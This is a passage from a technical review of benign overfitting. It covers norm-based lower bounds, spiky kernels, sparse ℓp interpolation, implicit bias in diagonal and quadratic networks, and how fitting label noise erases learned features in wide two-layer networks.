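- Its Sobolev norm is at most γ times the smallest norm of any function that fits the labels, where γ is a fixed number.

Suppose k lies strictly between d/q and 1.5d/q. Then for large enough n, with high probability, every such function has an excess error of at least

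C γ^(−qd/(kq − d)),

where C is positive and does not depend on n. The theorem also assumes noise at every input, a sufficiently smooth best predictor, and inputs whose density is neither too high nor too low anywhere in their region.

In the proof, a fixed share of the training inputs have noisy labels and lie at least about n^(−1/d) from their neighbours. The limit on the norm restricts how quickly the function can move away from most of these labels, so the noise distorts its predictions in a ball around each of those inputs. Each ball's volume is a fixed fraction of 1/n, so together the balls cover a share of the space that does not shrink as n grows.

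Allowing a rougher function weakens the lower bound on the error. For d = 3 and k = q = 2, the exponent of γ is −6, so doubling γ makes the bound 64 times smaller. If the norm exceeds the minimum by a factor that grows with n, the bound goes to zero and no longer rules out benign overfitting.

The condition on k also limits the theorem's scope. With q = 2, for example, no whole number k satisfies the condition in one, two or four dimensions. The kinks in ReLU networks make the norm infinite for k ≥ 2, so the theorem can apply to these networks only with k = 1 and q between d and 1.5d. Even then, someone would have to show that training keeps the norm within a fixed factor of the minimum.

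### Adding narrow spikes

A method can avoid these negative results by using one component for the signal and a much narrower one for the noise. Haas and colleagues do this by adding two kernels,

K(x, x′) = K_smooth(x, x′) + ρ K_spike(x, x′),

where the spike kernel equals 1 when x = x′ and is almost zero when they are slightly apart. On the training inputs, the spike term adds ρ to the diagonal of the kernel matrix and almost nothing elsewhere. It therefore acts as a ridge, as the kernel's curvature does in high dimension, and predictions at new inputs nearly always match ridge regression with the smooth kernel.

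The spikes must be slightly narrower than n^(−2/d), because that is roughly the distance between the closest two of n random inputs. Together they then cover only about 1/n of the space. For 1,000 examples in one dimension, each spike must be narrower than a millionth of the interval. Haas and colleagues prove that overfitting is benign in any fixed dimension if ρ also goes to zero, but more slowly than n^(−1/4). For suitable smooth targets, a tuned version learns at the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. Their negative result does not apply to this predictor because its derivatives near the training inputs are so large that its norm exceeds the minimum by an ever-growing factor.

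In a very wide network, a small ripple in the activation function has the same effect. Haas and colleagues added a sine wave of amplitude 0.014 and period 0.063 to the ReLU and trained 20,000 neurons on 15 noisy points on a circle. This network fitted every point with nearly optimal test error, whereas an ordinary ReLU network overfitted harmfully. Removing the ripple after training left a smooth curve close to the target. The neurons' ripples had added up at the training points and cancelled elsewhere. The theorem covers only the kernel, not this finite network.

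*Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2025, revised 2026) keeps the ordinary ReLU and changes the starting weights instead. A tiny fraction of the neurons start with Gaussian weights. Each other neuron is initially active only on a small cap of the sphere around a random centre, and the caps shrink as n grows. With high probability, no cap contains two training inputs. The Gaussian neurons then learn approximately what ridge regression would, and the cap neurons fit the remaining error at each training input.

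For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in any fixed dimension and bounded labels, they prove that training error and excess error both go to zero, and that the weights converge to an exact interpolator. For inputs in three-dimensional space, the width their proof requires for n examples grows as n¹⁰, which is about 10³⁰ neurons for 1,000 examples, ignoring constants. Training time grows as n³, up to logarithmic factors. In the infinite-width limit, which they computed for a linear target in three dimensions, the average excess error fell from 14.3% of the noise variance with 250 examples to 0.55% with 4,000.

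The proof works in the kernel regime, so the cap neurons barely change during training. The designer supplies the narrow features, and training only changes how the network combines them. Park and colleagues leave open whether such features can develop during training from initial weights that do not depend on n.

They also prove that gradient descent with a fixed kernel needs an average training time of at least order n to fit a fixed share of the noise. This supports the earlier objection to the same team's 2024 guarantee, whose stopping time does not grow with n.

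### Directions per training example

Harmless fitting of noise requires a large number of weak directions that can absorb the noise, relative to the number of examples. The spiky kernels show that this is possible even when the raw inputs are low-dimensional.

Suppose the i-th eigenvalue falls as i^(−1−1/d), as for the Laplace kernel. In terms of effective rank, with the constant in the definition set to 1, about n/d directions count as strong and the tail counts as about (d + 2)n directions. Each training example therefore has about d + 2 weak directions to absorb its noise, however large n becomes, so a higher dimension reduces the harm but more data does not. A spike kernel of width n^(−2/d) has roughly n² directions of similar strength, or n per example. Because this number grows with the data, overfitting can be benign even in one dimension.

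Inputs with many coordinates can still have too few weak directions. If the inputs lie on a curved surface inside a larger space, the dimension of the surface determines how fast the kernel's eigenvalues fall. For example, a Laplace kernel gains no new directions when points on a circle are written with 1,000 coordinates instead of two. In the CIFAR-10 results, overfitting was not benign even though each image has 3,072 numbers. This is consistent with the kernel calculation, although that calculation does not strictly apply to a trained ResNet.

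Feature learning can also reduce the number of directions available for fitting noise, because a network that responds only to a hidden direction u is effectively interpolating points on a line. To fit wrong labels harmlessly, the network must either keep some sensitivity to other directions or form very narrow spikes along u.

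## Does a stronger preference for simple solutions make fitting noise more harmful?

The trade-off between saving samples and spreading noise is clearest in sparse linear regression, where a simple solution is one with few nonzero weights.

### A sparse target with a million coordinates

Suppose each input has d independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1, and the label is y = x₁ + ε, with noise variance s² = 1. The learner does not know which coordinate matters. If n is smaller than d, infinitely many weight vectors θ fit every label. The *minimum-ℓp interpolator* is the one with the smallest value of

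‖θ‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |θᵢ|^p)^(1/p).

For p = 2, this is the ordinary Euclidean length, which favours no coordinate over another. For p = 1, it is the sum of absolute values, which favours vectors with many zeros. The excess error is the squared distance between the learned weights and the true ones. In this example, n = 1,000 and d = 1,000,000.

The ℓ2 interpolator keeps only the part of the target in the span of the training inputs, about n/d, or 0.1%, so it loses almost all of the signal. The noise adds only about 0.001 to the error. Benign overfitting with the ℓ2 norm requires a few strong input directions that carry the signal, which these inputs lack.

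The ℓ1 interpolator recovers a sparse target exactly from few noiseless examples. For noisy labels, Wang, Donhauser and Yang (2021), in *Tight bounds for minimum ℓ_1-norm interpolation of noisy data*, proved that its error is s²/log(d/n) plus smaller terms, or about 0.14 here. This disproved a conjecture that the error does not vanish as n and d grow. The error vanishes very slowly, however, and when d = n², halving it requires squaring the number of examples, from a thousand to a million. The theorem applies only when d is at most e^(c n^(1/5)) for some constant c, so it would not cover this example if c were 1. In simulations with n = 400, the formula was accurate for Gaussian inputs and two other distributions.

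The LASSO minimises the squared training error plus a multiple of ‖θ‖₁, so it also favours sparse solutions but does not have to fit every label. With a well-chosen penalty, its error is of order log(d)/n, or about 0.014, a tenth of the ℓ1 interpolator's.

Any interpolator has an error of at least about s²n/d, or 0.001. Multiplying the matrix of training inputs by the difference between the interpolator's weights and the true ones must give the noise vector. The noise vector has a squared length of about s²n, and the matrix can increase a vector's squared length by a factor of at most about d, so the difference in weights must have a squared length of at least about s²n/d. The ℓ1 interpolator's error is more than a hundred times this minimum, so the need to interpolate does not explain it.

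This happens because the ℓ1 solution has at most n nonzero weights, here 1,000. To leading order, fitting the noise requires weights whose absolute values sum to at least √(n/(2 log(d/n))), or about 8.5, compared with 1 for the target. With at most 1,000 of them nonzero, these weights add at least 8.5²/1,000, or about 0.07, to the squared error. A solution that spread the noise over all million coordinates could add as little as 0.001.

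### A moderate preference

Values of p between 1 and 2 can combine the two advantages. Donhauser, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Rates for Noisy Interpolation Require Rethinking the Effects of Inductive Bias*, proved that for any fixed p in this range and large enough n, the error is of order

d^(2p−2)/n^p + n/d,

within the range of d that the theorem allows. The first term is the loss of signal, which shrinks as p approaches 1. The second is the harm from the noise, whose hidden constant grows as p approaches 1. With d = n², the terms become n^(3p−4) and 1/n, so the error vanishes for p below 4/3. At p = 1.1 it falls as n^(−0.7), and ten times as many examples reduce it by a factor of five.

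*Closed-form ℓ_r norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) gives an approximation that helps explain this. The interpolator's weight on each coordinate depends on the sum, over the training set, of that coordinate times the label. The weight is roughly proportional to this sum raised to the power 1/(p − 1). In the example, the sum is about 1,000 for x₁ and typically about 45 in size for an irrelevant coordinate. At p = 2 the power is 1, and the million small weights together outweigh the large one. At p = 1.1 the power is 10, so x₁ stands out clearly. But no weight is exactly zero, and the noise can still spread over more coordinates than in the ℓ1 solution.

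The table's estimates for the example use a standard approximation for Gaussian inputs, which treats each learned weight as a shrunken version of the true weight plus random noise.

| Method | Weight on x₁ | Error from x₁ | Error from all other coordinates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 interpolation | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 1.00 |
| p = 1.25 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.004 | 0.36 |
| p = 1.1 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
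| ℓ1 interpolation | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| LASSO, best penalty | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

As the preference for sparse solutions gets stronger, the estimate of x₁ steadily improves but the noise does more and more harm. The total error is lowest at an intermediate strength, though still higher than the LASSO's. The theorem may not cover p = 1.1 with a million coordinates, because it requires p to exceed 1 by a multiple of 1/log log d, which is about 0.38 at that size. Donhauser and colleagues do not have a formula for the best p.

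Donhauser and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with n = 100 and d = 5,000, where the best p was 1 without noise and between 1 and 2 with noise. The pattern also held when they classified leukaemia samples from 7,070 measurements, with 65 training examples, after flipping some labels at random. For classification, their theorem gives the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors when d grows faster than n² and p is close enough to 1. In practice, they recommend regularised methods over any interpolator when data are noisy.

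Exact fitting can also increase test error when the preference for simple solutions is weak, even with perfect labels. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) studies a model in which inputs vary 100 times as much along the signal direction as along each of 50,000 others. With 500 examples, the minimum-ℓ2 interpolator learns only half of the correct weight on the signal, so it misses a quarter of the signal's variance. The best combination of training inputs reaches the same test error with about 15 examples, but only by overshooting the training labels.

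### Filter size and rotations

The trade-off also exists for nonlinear targets. *Strong Inductive Biases Provably Prevent Harmless Interpolation* (Aerni, Milanta and colleagues, 2023) studies convolutional kernels, which compare two inputs patch by patch and average the results. These kernels can combine coordinates nonlinearly only if they are in the same patch of k neighbouring coordinates, so a smaller k means a stronger preference for local functions.

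Suppose the target is x₁x₂ and the d coordinates are random signs. Only about dk pairs of coordinates share a patch, compared with about d²/2 pairs in all. The signal part of the interpolator's error is of order (dk/n)², so smaller patches help. For the noise, what matters is how many products of each degree the patches contain. There are about dk^(L−1) products of degree L, up to constants. If n lies between dk^(L−1) and dk^L, the noise part is of order

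s² (dk^(L−1)/n + n/(dk^L)).

This is the earlier kernel formula, except that the number of products grows by a factor of k with each degree instead of a factor of d. With small patches, the number of samples is therefore never far from the number of products of some degree, and noise harms kernel interpolation most when the two numbers are close. The table shows two cases for d = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000, ignoring constants.

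| Patch size k | Signal part | Noise part |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.2 s² |
| 16 | 0.0003 | 0.5 s² |

Aerni and colleagues call interpolation harmless if its error shrinks as fast as that of the best ridge estimator, which is a stricter condition than benign overfitting. In their worked case, n grows as d² and the noise variance falls as d^(−0.6). By their formulas, interpolation is then harmless for patches larger than about d^0.6 and harmful for smaller ones. The best ridge estimator itself fits part of the noise above this threshold, but almost none of it below.

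They then trained convolutional networks on 200 small images of circles and crosses, with 20% of the labels flipped. The shapes were at most 5 × 5 pixels, so a 5 × 5 filter suited the task best, and with clean labels it gave the lowest test error. With flipped labels, networks with small filters did clearly worse when they interpolated than when training stopped at the best moment, at which point they had fitted none of the wrong labels. Networks with large filters did equally well either way, and at their best moment had already fitted all the wrong labels. Widening the convolutional layer did not remove the gap for small filters, so a shortage of weights is unlikely to explain it.

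A second experiment used 7,680 satellite images in ten land-use classes, with a fifth of the images mislabelled. Aerni and colleagues added rotated copies of every image to encourage a network to ignore orientation. Adding just one copy of each image, turned by 180 degrees, made interpolation harmful. Every copy carried the same label as the original, so the network had to reproduce each wrong label at several orientations. In both experiments they used test error to choose the stopping time, which slightly favours early stopping.

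### How training from small weights leads to sparse solutions

In regression, a penalty or norm sets the preference. In a network it can come from the starting weights. A *diagonal linear network* computes

f(x) = Σᵢ (uᵢ² − vᵢ²) xᵢ.

It can represent only linear functions, with θᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ² as the weight on xᵢ, but gradient descent updates uᵢ and vᵢ rather than θᵢ itself. The gradient with respect to uᵢ is proportional to uᵢ, so a weight initially grows exponentially, at a rate set by how strongly its coordinate correlates with the labels.

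Suppose all uᵢ and vᵢ start at α = 0.001 in the example with a million coordinates. The average product of label and coordinate is about 1 for x₁ and at most about 0.22 in absolute value for the others, so while u₁ grows a thousandfold, the fastest-growing irrelevant weight grows only about fivefold. A larger α leaves less time for this gap to build up.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out where training ends. With infinitely small steps, if the network fits all the labels, its solution has the smallest value of

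α² Σᵢ Q(θᵢ/α²), where Q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

Q is close to z²/4 for small z and to |z| log|z| for large z. A large α therefore gives the ℓ2 interpolator, as in the kernel regime, and a very small α gives the ℓ1 interpolator. When the target has r nonzero weights and there is little noise, learning it requires on the order of r log d examples in the ℓ1 limit and on the order of d in the kernel regime. For some problems, approaching the ℓ1 limit requires an exponentially small α. With three or more layers, a moderately small α is enough.

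How long the network trains determines how much noise it fits. *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (Berthier, 2025) shows that for very small starting weights, the average of θ over training up to time t approximately solves the LASSO problem with a penalty proportional to 1/t. The match is exact under a condition on how the LASSO solution changes with the penalty, and this condition held in 76% of 1,000 small random problems. In the example, stopping at the right time therefore gives an error of order 0.014, while training until the network fits every label gives about 0.14. *Implicit Regularization for Optimal Sparse Recovery* (Vaškevičius, Kanade and Rebeschini, 2019) proved that early stopping reaches the best possible rate for noisy sparse regression, and *Implicit Sparse Regularization* (2021) extends this to deeper diagonal networks.

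Networks trained to the end may not reach the ℓ1 solution. Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, proved that with three or more layers, the distance to it shrinks in proportion to the starting scale. With two layers, the distance shrinks as that scale to the power 1 − ϱ, where ϱ is below 1 and depends on the data. In their noisy experiments ϱ was very close to 1, so reducing the starting scale brought two-layer networks closer to the ℓ1 solution only slowly.

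The results for intermediate p suggest that this could be an advantage. Zhang and Louis assign each starting scale an effective p between 1 and 2, and find that the size of the trained weights changes with n much as it does for that p. But they prove no new error bounds, so their work does not establish that these networks reach the fast rates.

Other training choices also affect the preference for simple solutions. Matt and Stöger cite results that stochastic gradient descent with large steps has a similar effect to a smaller starting scale. *Mind the Drift* (2026) also describes the preference under large steps using an effective starting scale that depends on the path of training. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) shows that, for deeper diagonal networks and more general two-layer ones, vanishingly small starting weights lead to the solution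 with the smallest modified ℓ1 norm.

### From sparse weights to few directions

A two-layer network with a quadratic activation relates this to hidden directions. Leaving out constants, it computes

f(x) = Σⱼ (wⱼ·x)² = xᵀSx, with S = Σⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ.

Each nonzero eigenvalue of S belongs to a direction that the network uses. A single-index target such as (u·x)² depends on one direction, and a multi-index target depends on a few. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, which here equals the sum of the eigenvalues of S. Since no eigenvalue is negative, this is an ℓ1 penalty on the eigenvalues and favours solutions that use few directions. *The Nuclear Route* (Erba, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) uses this equivalence to calculate the test error of such networks.

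Small starting weights can have a similar effect without weight decay. *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations* (Li, Ma and Zhang, 2017) proved that gradient descent can recover a d × d matrix with r nonzero eigenvalues from about dr² random measurements, ignoring logarithmic factors, and adapted the method to quadratic networks. For r = 1 and d = 1,000, that is on the order of a thousand measurements, whereas a general quadratic has about half a million coefficients. But Berthier warns that small starting weights do not in general lead to the matrix with the smallest sum of singular values, so the result for diagonal networks does not directly extend to matrices.

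### When more data makes predictions worse

Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, calculate how weight decay and sample size affect the excess error of both models. Their targets have many components of decreasing strength, with the i-th of size about i^(−γ) for some γ > 1/2. The effective sample size N is n for the diagonal network and n/d for the quadratic one. With noisy labels, very weak weight decay, and N well below d, the excess error is of order

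N^(−1+1/(2γ)) + ρ(N/d).

The first term comes from components that the network has not yet learned, so it falls with more data. The second term comes from fitted noise and rises with more data. The second term is 1/log(d/N) for the diagonal network, the same as for ℓ1 interpolation, and (N/d)^(2/5) for the quadratic network. The table compares very weak weight decay with well-chosen weight decay for a quadratic network with d = 1,000 and γ = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

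| Training examples | N | Very weak weight decay | Best weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 500,000 | 500 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Near N = d, between the last two rows, the error under very weak weight decay has a peak that grows without limit as the decay goes to zero. The best weight decay, which is of order √(N/d) in the range where it matters most, removes this peak and achieves the best rate possible for any method.

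The eigenvalues of S explain the rise in error. A few large ones correspond to directions in the target, and a continuous band of small ones comes from fitted noise. With 100,000 examples and unit noise variance, about 20 eigenvalues lie above the band. More rise above it as the data set grows towards N = d, but the sum of the squared eigenvalues in the band grows faster. The network therefore learns more true features while its predictions get worse. The best weight decay removes the band and shrinks the large eigenvalues only slightly.

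These formulas describe the solution with the lowest penalised training error, which gradient descent may not reach. They also rest on equations that theorists have proved only when N/d and the weight decay stay fixed, though simulations with d from 100 to 800 closely match the predictions.

### How far the comparison extends to ordinary networks

Woodworth and colleagues found a similar dependence on the starting scale in deep ReLU networks, with standard starting weights at the edge of the kernel regime. But no one knows of a norm equivalent to ℓ1 for these networks, so researchers cannot yet determine from theory how strongly the networks prefer simple solutions or how much that preference harms predictions when labels are noisy.

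The direct evidence is also limited to preferences that the designer imposes. In the experiments by Aerni and colleagues, the filter size and the rotated copies set the preference. Donhauser and colleagues did something similar with convolutional tangent kernels on 500 digit images. Adding layers raised the test error with clean labels, which they took as a sign of a weaker preference. With label noise, a medium depth was best. Neither team varied how much a network changes its features during training, so their results do not show that feature learning itself makes noise more harmful. (Whether long training also damages the learned features is a separate question.)

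Diagonal and quadratic networks may also exaggerate the harm of fitting noise. They can fit noise only with linear or quadratic functions of the input, and the error peaks when there are barely enough of these functions to fit all the labels. A wide ReLU network could in principle also fit noise with higher-degree functions, as high-dimensional kernels do, but the theorems for sparse and low-rank models do not show whether training finds such a solution.

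## Does fitting the noise erase the learned features?

Theory predicts that fitting the noise erases the learned features in wide two-layer networks trained on noisy single-index data. Montanari and Urbani follow one such network from its random start until it interpolates. The network finds the hidden direction u early and then predicts almost as well as possible for a long time. When it fits the noise, it loses nearly all of its alignment with u and ends with the test error of a kernel method. They call this *feature unlearning*. It happens because the network cannot fit noise until its second-layer weights are very large.

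### Why fitting noise takes large weights

The network is again f(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x), with each first-layer vector wᵢ kept at length 1. The wᵢ start in random directions, and all the second-layer weights aᵢ start at the same constant, such as 1. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps then trains both layers together on a fixed set of n examples. The inputs are Gaussian and the labels are

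y = φ(u·x) + ε,

where the noise ε has variance s². The function φ has a linear part, so the labels point towards u from the start. The number of examples is n = αmd for some fixed α. Since the first layer has md weights, α = 0.3 means about three weights per example.

Suppose the network fits every label exactly. Multiply its output at each training input by the noise in that label, and average over the training set:

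(1/n) Σⱼ εⱼ f(xⱼ) = (1/n) Σⱼ εⱼ (φ(u·xⱼ) + εⱼ) ≈ s².

The noise is independent of the target, so only the average of εⱼ² remains. But f is a weighted average of neurons, so the same quantity also equals

(1/m) Σᵢ aᵢ [(1/n) Σⱼ εⱼ σ(wᵢ·xⱼ)].

The square bracket measures how well a single neuron matches the noise. A neuron has only d adjustable first-layer weights, and even the best choice of them cannot make the bracket much larger than Ls√(d/n), where L is the steepest slope of σ. (For a linear neuron with slope 1, the best choice gives the length of the vector (1/n) Σⱼ εⱼxⱼ, which is about s√(d/n).) To reach s², the average size of the second-layer weights must therefore be at least about

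(s/L) √(n/d) = (s/L) √(αm).

This argument goes back to a theorem Peter Bartlett published in 1996. With m = 10,000 neurons, √m is 100, so weights that start at 1 have to grow a hundredfold, up to constants. For α = 0.3 and s = L = 1, the bound is 55.

Adding neurons does not remove this limit. Montanari and Urbani also considered labels that are pure noise of variance 1, with the second-layer weights fixed at 1. They calculated that, for their chosen activation, even an infinitely wide network can fit the noise only if there are fewer than about 1.18 examples per input dimension.

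### Three periods of training

The table summarises training for large m. Time is scaled so that the network learns u in a time of order one. The errors are for a target with the same shape as the activation, φ = σ, which the network can represent exactly.

| Time | Second-layer weights | Overlap with u | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Order 1 | Rises towards 1 | Falls to about s² | Falls to about s² |
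| Well above 1, well below m | Far below √m | Changes little | Falls slowly | Nearly constant |
| Order m and later | Order √m | Falls to order 1/√m | Falls to 0 | Rises to a kernel method's error |

In the first period, the weights are too small to fit the noise in the labels, so training and test error fall together. Both approach s², the best achievable error. By then, the network has learned everything it can about the target.

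Overfitting begins only after a long delay because the second-layer weights grow slowly. Each aᵢ changes at a rate equal to α times the average product of its neuron's output and the current training errors. Once only noise remains in those errors, a neuron that matches the noise as well as possible has an average product of about s/√(αm). Its weight then grows at a rate of about s√(α/m), so it takes a time of order m to reach √m.

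Montanari and Urbani found this growth rate in a more detailed analysis of pure-noise labels. The neurons take a time of order √m to turn towards directions that match the noise, and the training error hardly changes while they do. For single-index data, they calculated that a finite-width network's initial departure from the infinite-width limit grows like t/m, which also suggests that the first period's behaviour breaks down at times of order m.

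If the constants are moderate, the useful period with 10,000 neurons therefore lasts thousands of times longer than it takes to find u. A larger network starts to overfit later if the ratio of examples to weights stays the same.

In the last period, the second-layer weights change slowly and everything else adjusts quickly. At each moment, the training error is close to the value it would reach if the second-layer weights stopped growing. The training error reaches zero when a/√m passes a threshold that depends on α, the noise and the target. Whether these two values match exactly in the limit is an open problem.

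### Why the hidden direction disappears

If all the neurons still pointed along u when their second-layer weights reached 100, the output would be about 100 times too large. Gradient descent therefore turns the neurons away from u as the weights grow.

All the neurons behave alike in this model, so let a be their common second-layer weight and v their overlap with u. The part of the output of degree k in u·x is then proportional to avᵏ. In the numerical solutions, av stays close to 1 late in training. If a = 100 and v = 0.01, for example, the linear part has a factor of 1, the quadratic part 0.01 and the cubic part 0.0001. The network still uses u, but only for the linear part of the target.

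A rotationally invariant kernel also learns only the linear part, because n grows in proportion to d in this calculation. The final excess error of the network is approximately

N + γ²Q,

where N is the variance of the target's nonlinear part, Q is the variance of a single neuron's nonlinear part, and γ is the value of a/√m at which the network interpolates. The second term comes from fitting the noise. It also depends on N, because γ² is proportional to s² + N. The network has to memorise the nonlinear part of the target as if it were more noise.

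In one of Montanari and Urbani's main examples, the noise variance is 0.36 and the target has a variance of about 1.07, of which 0.9 is linear. The excess error is close to zero at the end of the first period, but after interpolation it is at least 0.17, almost half the noise variance, not counting the γ²Q term.

A network whose second-layer weights start at order √m skips the first period and ends with a similar error. At finite width, it can do slightly better than the kernel limit. If the target and the activation both have quadratic parts, this advantage shrinks roughly as 1/√m in the calculations, which is consistent with the factor of 0.01 for the quadratic part at m = 10,000.

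### What is proved and what is calculated

Montanari and Urbani prove two results about the early part of training. The first limits how soon overfitting can begin. Gradient descent never increases the training error, and the training error limits how fast each second-layer weight can change, so these weights grow at most in proportion to time. For bounded activations with bounded slope, the gap between test and training error is therefore at most a constant times (1 + t)²/√m, which stays small until t approaches m^(1/4). For m = 10,000, this bound keeps the gap small only until a time of about 10, while according to the calculations, overfitting starts at a time of order 10,000.

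The second theorem shows that the network closely follows the infinite-width equations up to a time of order (log m)^(1/3). If the constant is 1, that time is only about 2 for 10,000 neurons. Neither theorem shows that the network eventually interpolates or that it loses u.

Those conclusions come from *dynamical mean-field theory*, a method from statistical physics. When n and d are very large, it replaces the training of all the weights with equations for a few averages, such as the overlap with u. To make these equations manageable for large m, Montanari and Urbani approximate each example's error, as a function of the weights, by a Gaussian random function with the same mean and covariance. They then solve the equations numerically for increasing widths and extrapolate. The range of widths is too small to determine how long the last period takes.

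Simulations support the approximation. Montanari and Urbani trained real two-layer networks on pure-noise labels with stochastic gradient descent, and the second-layer weights and training error closely followed the equations. When they divided time by m and the weights by √m, the curves for different widths nearly coincided. They also trained real networks on single-index data with d = 200, α = 0.3 and s = 0.3, and compared the weights and both errors with the theory. But their plots of the overlap with u come from the equations alone.

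The equal starting weights are a more serious limitation. They make all the neurons behave alike, so some cannot stay aligned with u while others fit the noise. Park and colleagues' localized starting weights allow this separation and so protect the part of the network that carries the signal, although only in the kernel regime. The lower bound on the average second-layer weight also applies to unequal weights, but the prediction that every neuron loses its alignment with u may not.

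The analysis also applies only to targets that the network starts to learn at once. Zhang and colleagues point out that mean-field methods of this kind follow training for a time that does not grow with d, so these methods miss targets whose directions take longer to find, unless training starts near the answer. Montanari and Urbani expect a similar separation of time scales for targets with several directions, but leave this to future work. *Theory of learning of high-dimensional controlled non-linear dynamical systems (I)* (2026) relates the same two-stage picture to training dynamical systems, but it relies on Montanari and Urbani's result and does not test it independently.

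### Unlearning without repeated examples

A network can also lose a learned direction when it never sees the same example twice. Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, train a similar two-layer network on single-index data with a fresh batch at every step. The batch size is proportional to d, and all the second-layer weights again start at the same value. In the limit of infinite width, two numbers describe the whole network: the overlap R between each neuron and u, and the second-layer weight a. They follow the equations

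dR/dt = a(1 − R²) (S′(R) − ½ a T′(R)),

da/dt = S(R) − a T(R).

S(R) is the average product of the target and the output of a neuron with overlap R, and T(R) is the average product of the outputs of two such neurons. If φₖ and cₖ are the coefficients of the target and the activation in Hermite polynomials of unit variance, then

S(R) = Σₖ φₖcₖRᵏ and T(R) = Σₖ cₖ²R²ᵏ.

These equations are the same as those Montanari and Urbani obtain for their first period, except for the unit of time. They do not include the noise variance, so fitting noise cannot cause any unlearning that they describe.

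Training again has a fast stage and a slow one. First R rises from zero while a hardly changes, until the bracket in the first equation vanishes. This happens on the curve

a = 2S′(R)/T′(R).

Both numbers then drift slowly along the curve. Near R = 0 the curve is close to a = φ₁/(c₁R), so a larger a means a smaller overlap. If the second equation makes a grow there, the network moves towards infinite a and zero R. The product aR approaches φ₁/c₁, the value at which the network reproduces the linear part of the target. All the higher-degree parts vanish, as in the late stage of noise fitting.

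Imai and colleagues prove that this happens under two conditions. The first is a mismatch between the target and the activation. Let k₁ be the lowest degree above 1 that appears in the activation, and k₀ the lowest degree above 1 that appears in both the activation and the target. The condition holds if k₀ + 1 > 2k₁, or if k₀ + 1 < 2k₁ and the two degree-k₀ coefficients have opposite signs. For an activation with a quadratic part, this means the target either has a quadratic part of the opposite sign or shares no nonlinear part below degree 4 with the activation. Neurons aligned with u would then add curvature that the target lacks. Large weights on poorly aligned neurons avoid that curvature.

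The second condition is that a must start large enough for the fast stage to end on the part of the curve that leads towards R = 0. The table applies the equations to one of Imai and colleagues' examples, using the three starting values they simulated. In this example, the target and the activation have terms up to degree 5 and differ only in the sign of the quadratic term.

| Starting a | Overlap after the fast stage | Later development |
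|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 | The overlap rises to 1 |
| 9 | 0.10 | a falls to about 8.4, then the overlap jumps and rises to 1 |
| 10 | 0.09 | a grows without limit and the overlap falls to 0 |

The boundary lies at about 9.3, and a network unlearns only if its initial second layer is larger than that. This agrees with the general rule that large second-layer weights bring a network closer to the kernel regime. The boundary depends strongly on the target. For a target with terms up to degree 3 and a quadratic term twice as strong, it is only about 0.4, so a network that starts at a = 1 unlearns.

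The overlap lost in these examples is small, at most about 0.09 in the first and 0.24 in the second, whereas Montanari and Urbani's network loses an overlap close to 1. The decline is also slow. When the opposing quadratic term causes it, R falls as t^(−1/3), so t must grow eightfold for the overlap to halve.

The proof assumes that the fast and slow stages are completely separate. Imai and colleagues base this assumption on numerical solutions and justify it analytically only for small R. They also trained real networks of 500 and 1,000 neurons with d = 10,000, using 10,000 fresh examples per step for up to 10,000 steps. The overlap gradually declined while the second-layer weights grew, as the equations predict, but the runs were too short to show whether the overlap would reach zero.

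With fresh data, however, training follows the gradient of the test error itself, so the test error keeps falling during unlearning and levels off at the value for the kernel regime. Stopping earlier would preserve some overlap with u but would not improve the network's predictions.

Montanari and Urbani's late-training analysis covers the case where the target has the same shape as the activation. The mismatch condition then fails, because every shared coefficient has the same sign and k₀ equals k₁. With fresh data, their network would keep its alignment with u, so its unlearning must come from fitting a fixed set of noisy labels.

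### Which network keeps the sample advantage

In Montanari and Urbani's model, a network that stops training early learns the nonlinear part of the target from a number of examples proportional to d, while a rotationally invariant kernel needs on the order of d² or more. If the same network trains on the same examples until it interpolates, it loses this advantage and has roughly the kernel's error. The stopping time doesn't need to be precise, because the test error stays nearly constant from the end of the first period until times of order m. Limiting the second-layer weights would also prevent interpolation, since the network cannot fit the noise while they are small.

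Zhang and colleagues found that first-layer training on multi-index targets has to stop early even without label noise, because the strongest direction eventually crowds out the others.

These results are consistent with the proofs that fitting the noise is harmless in the patch and cluster models. Those models have far more dimensions than examples, so each input has a direction it barely shares with the others. The bound on the second-layer weights depends on √(n/d), which is then below 1, so the weights need not grow and the neurons need not turn away from the signal. Montanari and Urbani's network has αm examples per input dimension, or 3,000 for m = 10,000 and α = 0.3. With that many examples, inputs no longer have directions of their own, and the network can fit the noise only by using large weights to combine the nonlinear parts of many neurons.

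Practical data sets may lie between these extremes. CIFAR-10 has about 16 training images per input coordinate, so √(n/d) is about 4 and the bound allows interpolation with much smaller weights than in the 10,000-neuron example. But the bound is only a minimum, and it applies to two-layer networks with inputs that vary equally in all directions. It does not predict the behavior of deep networks, some of which show no late rise in test error.

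## Do deep networks on real images need to stop before fitting wrong labels?

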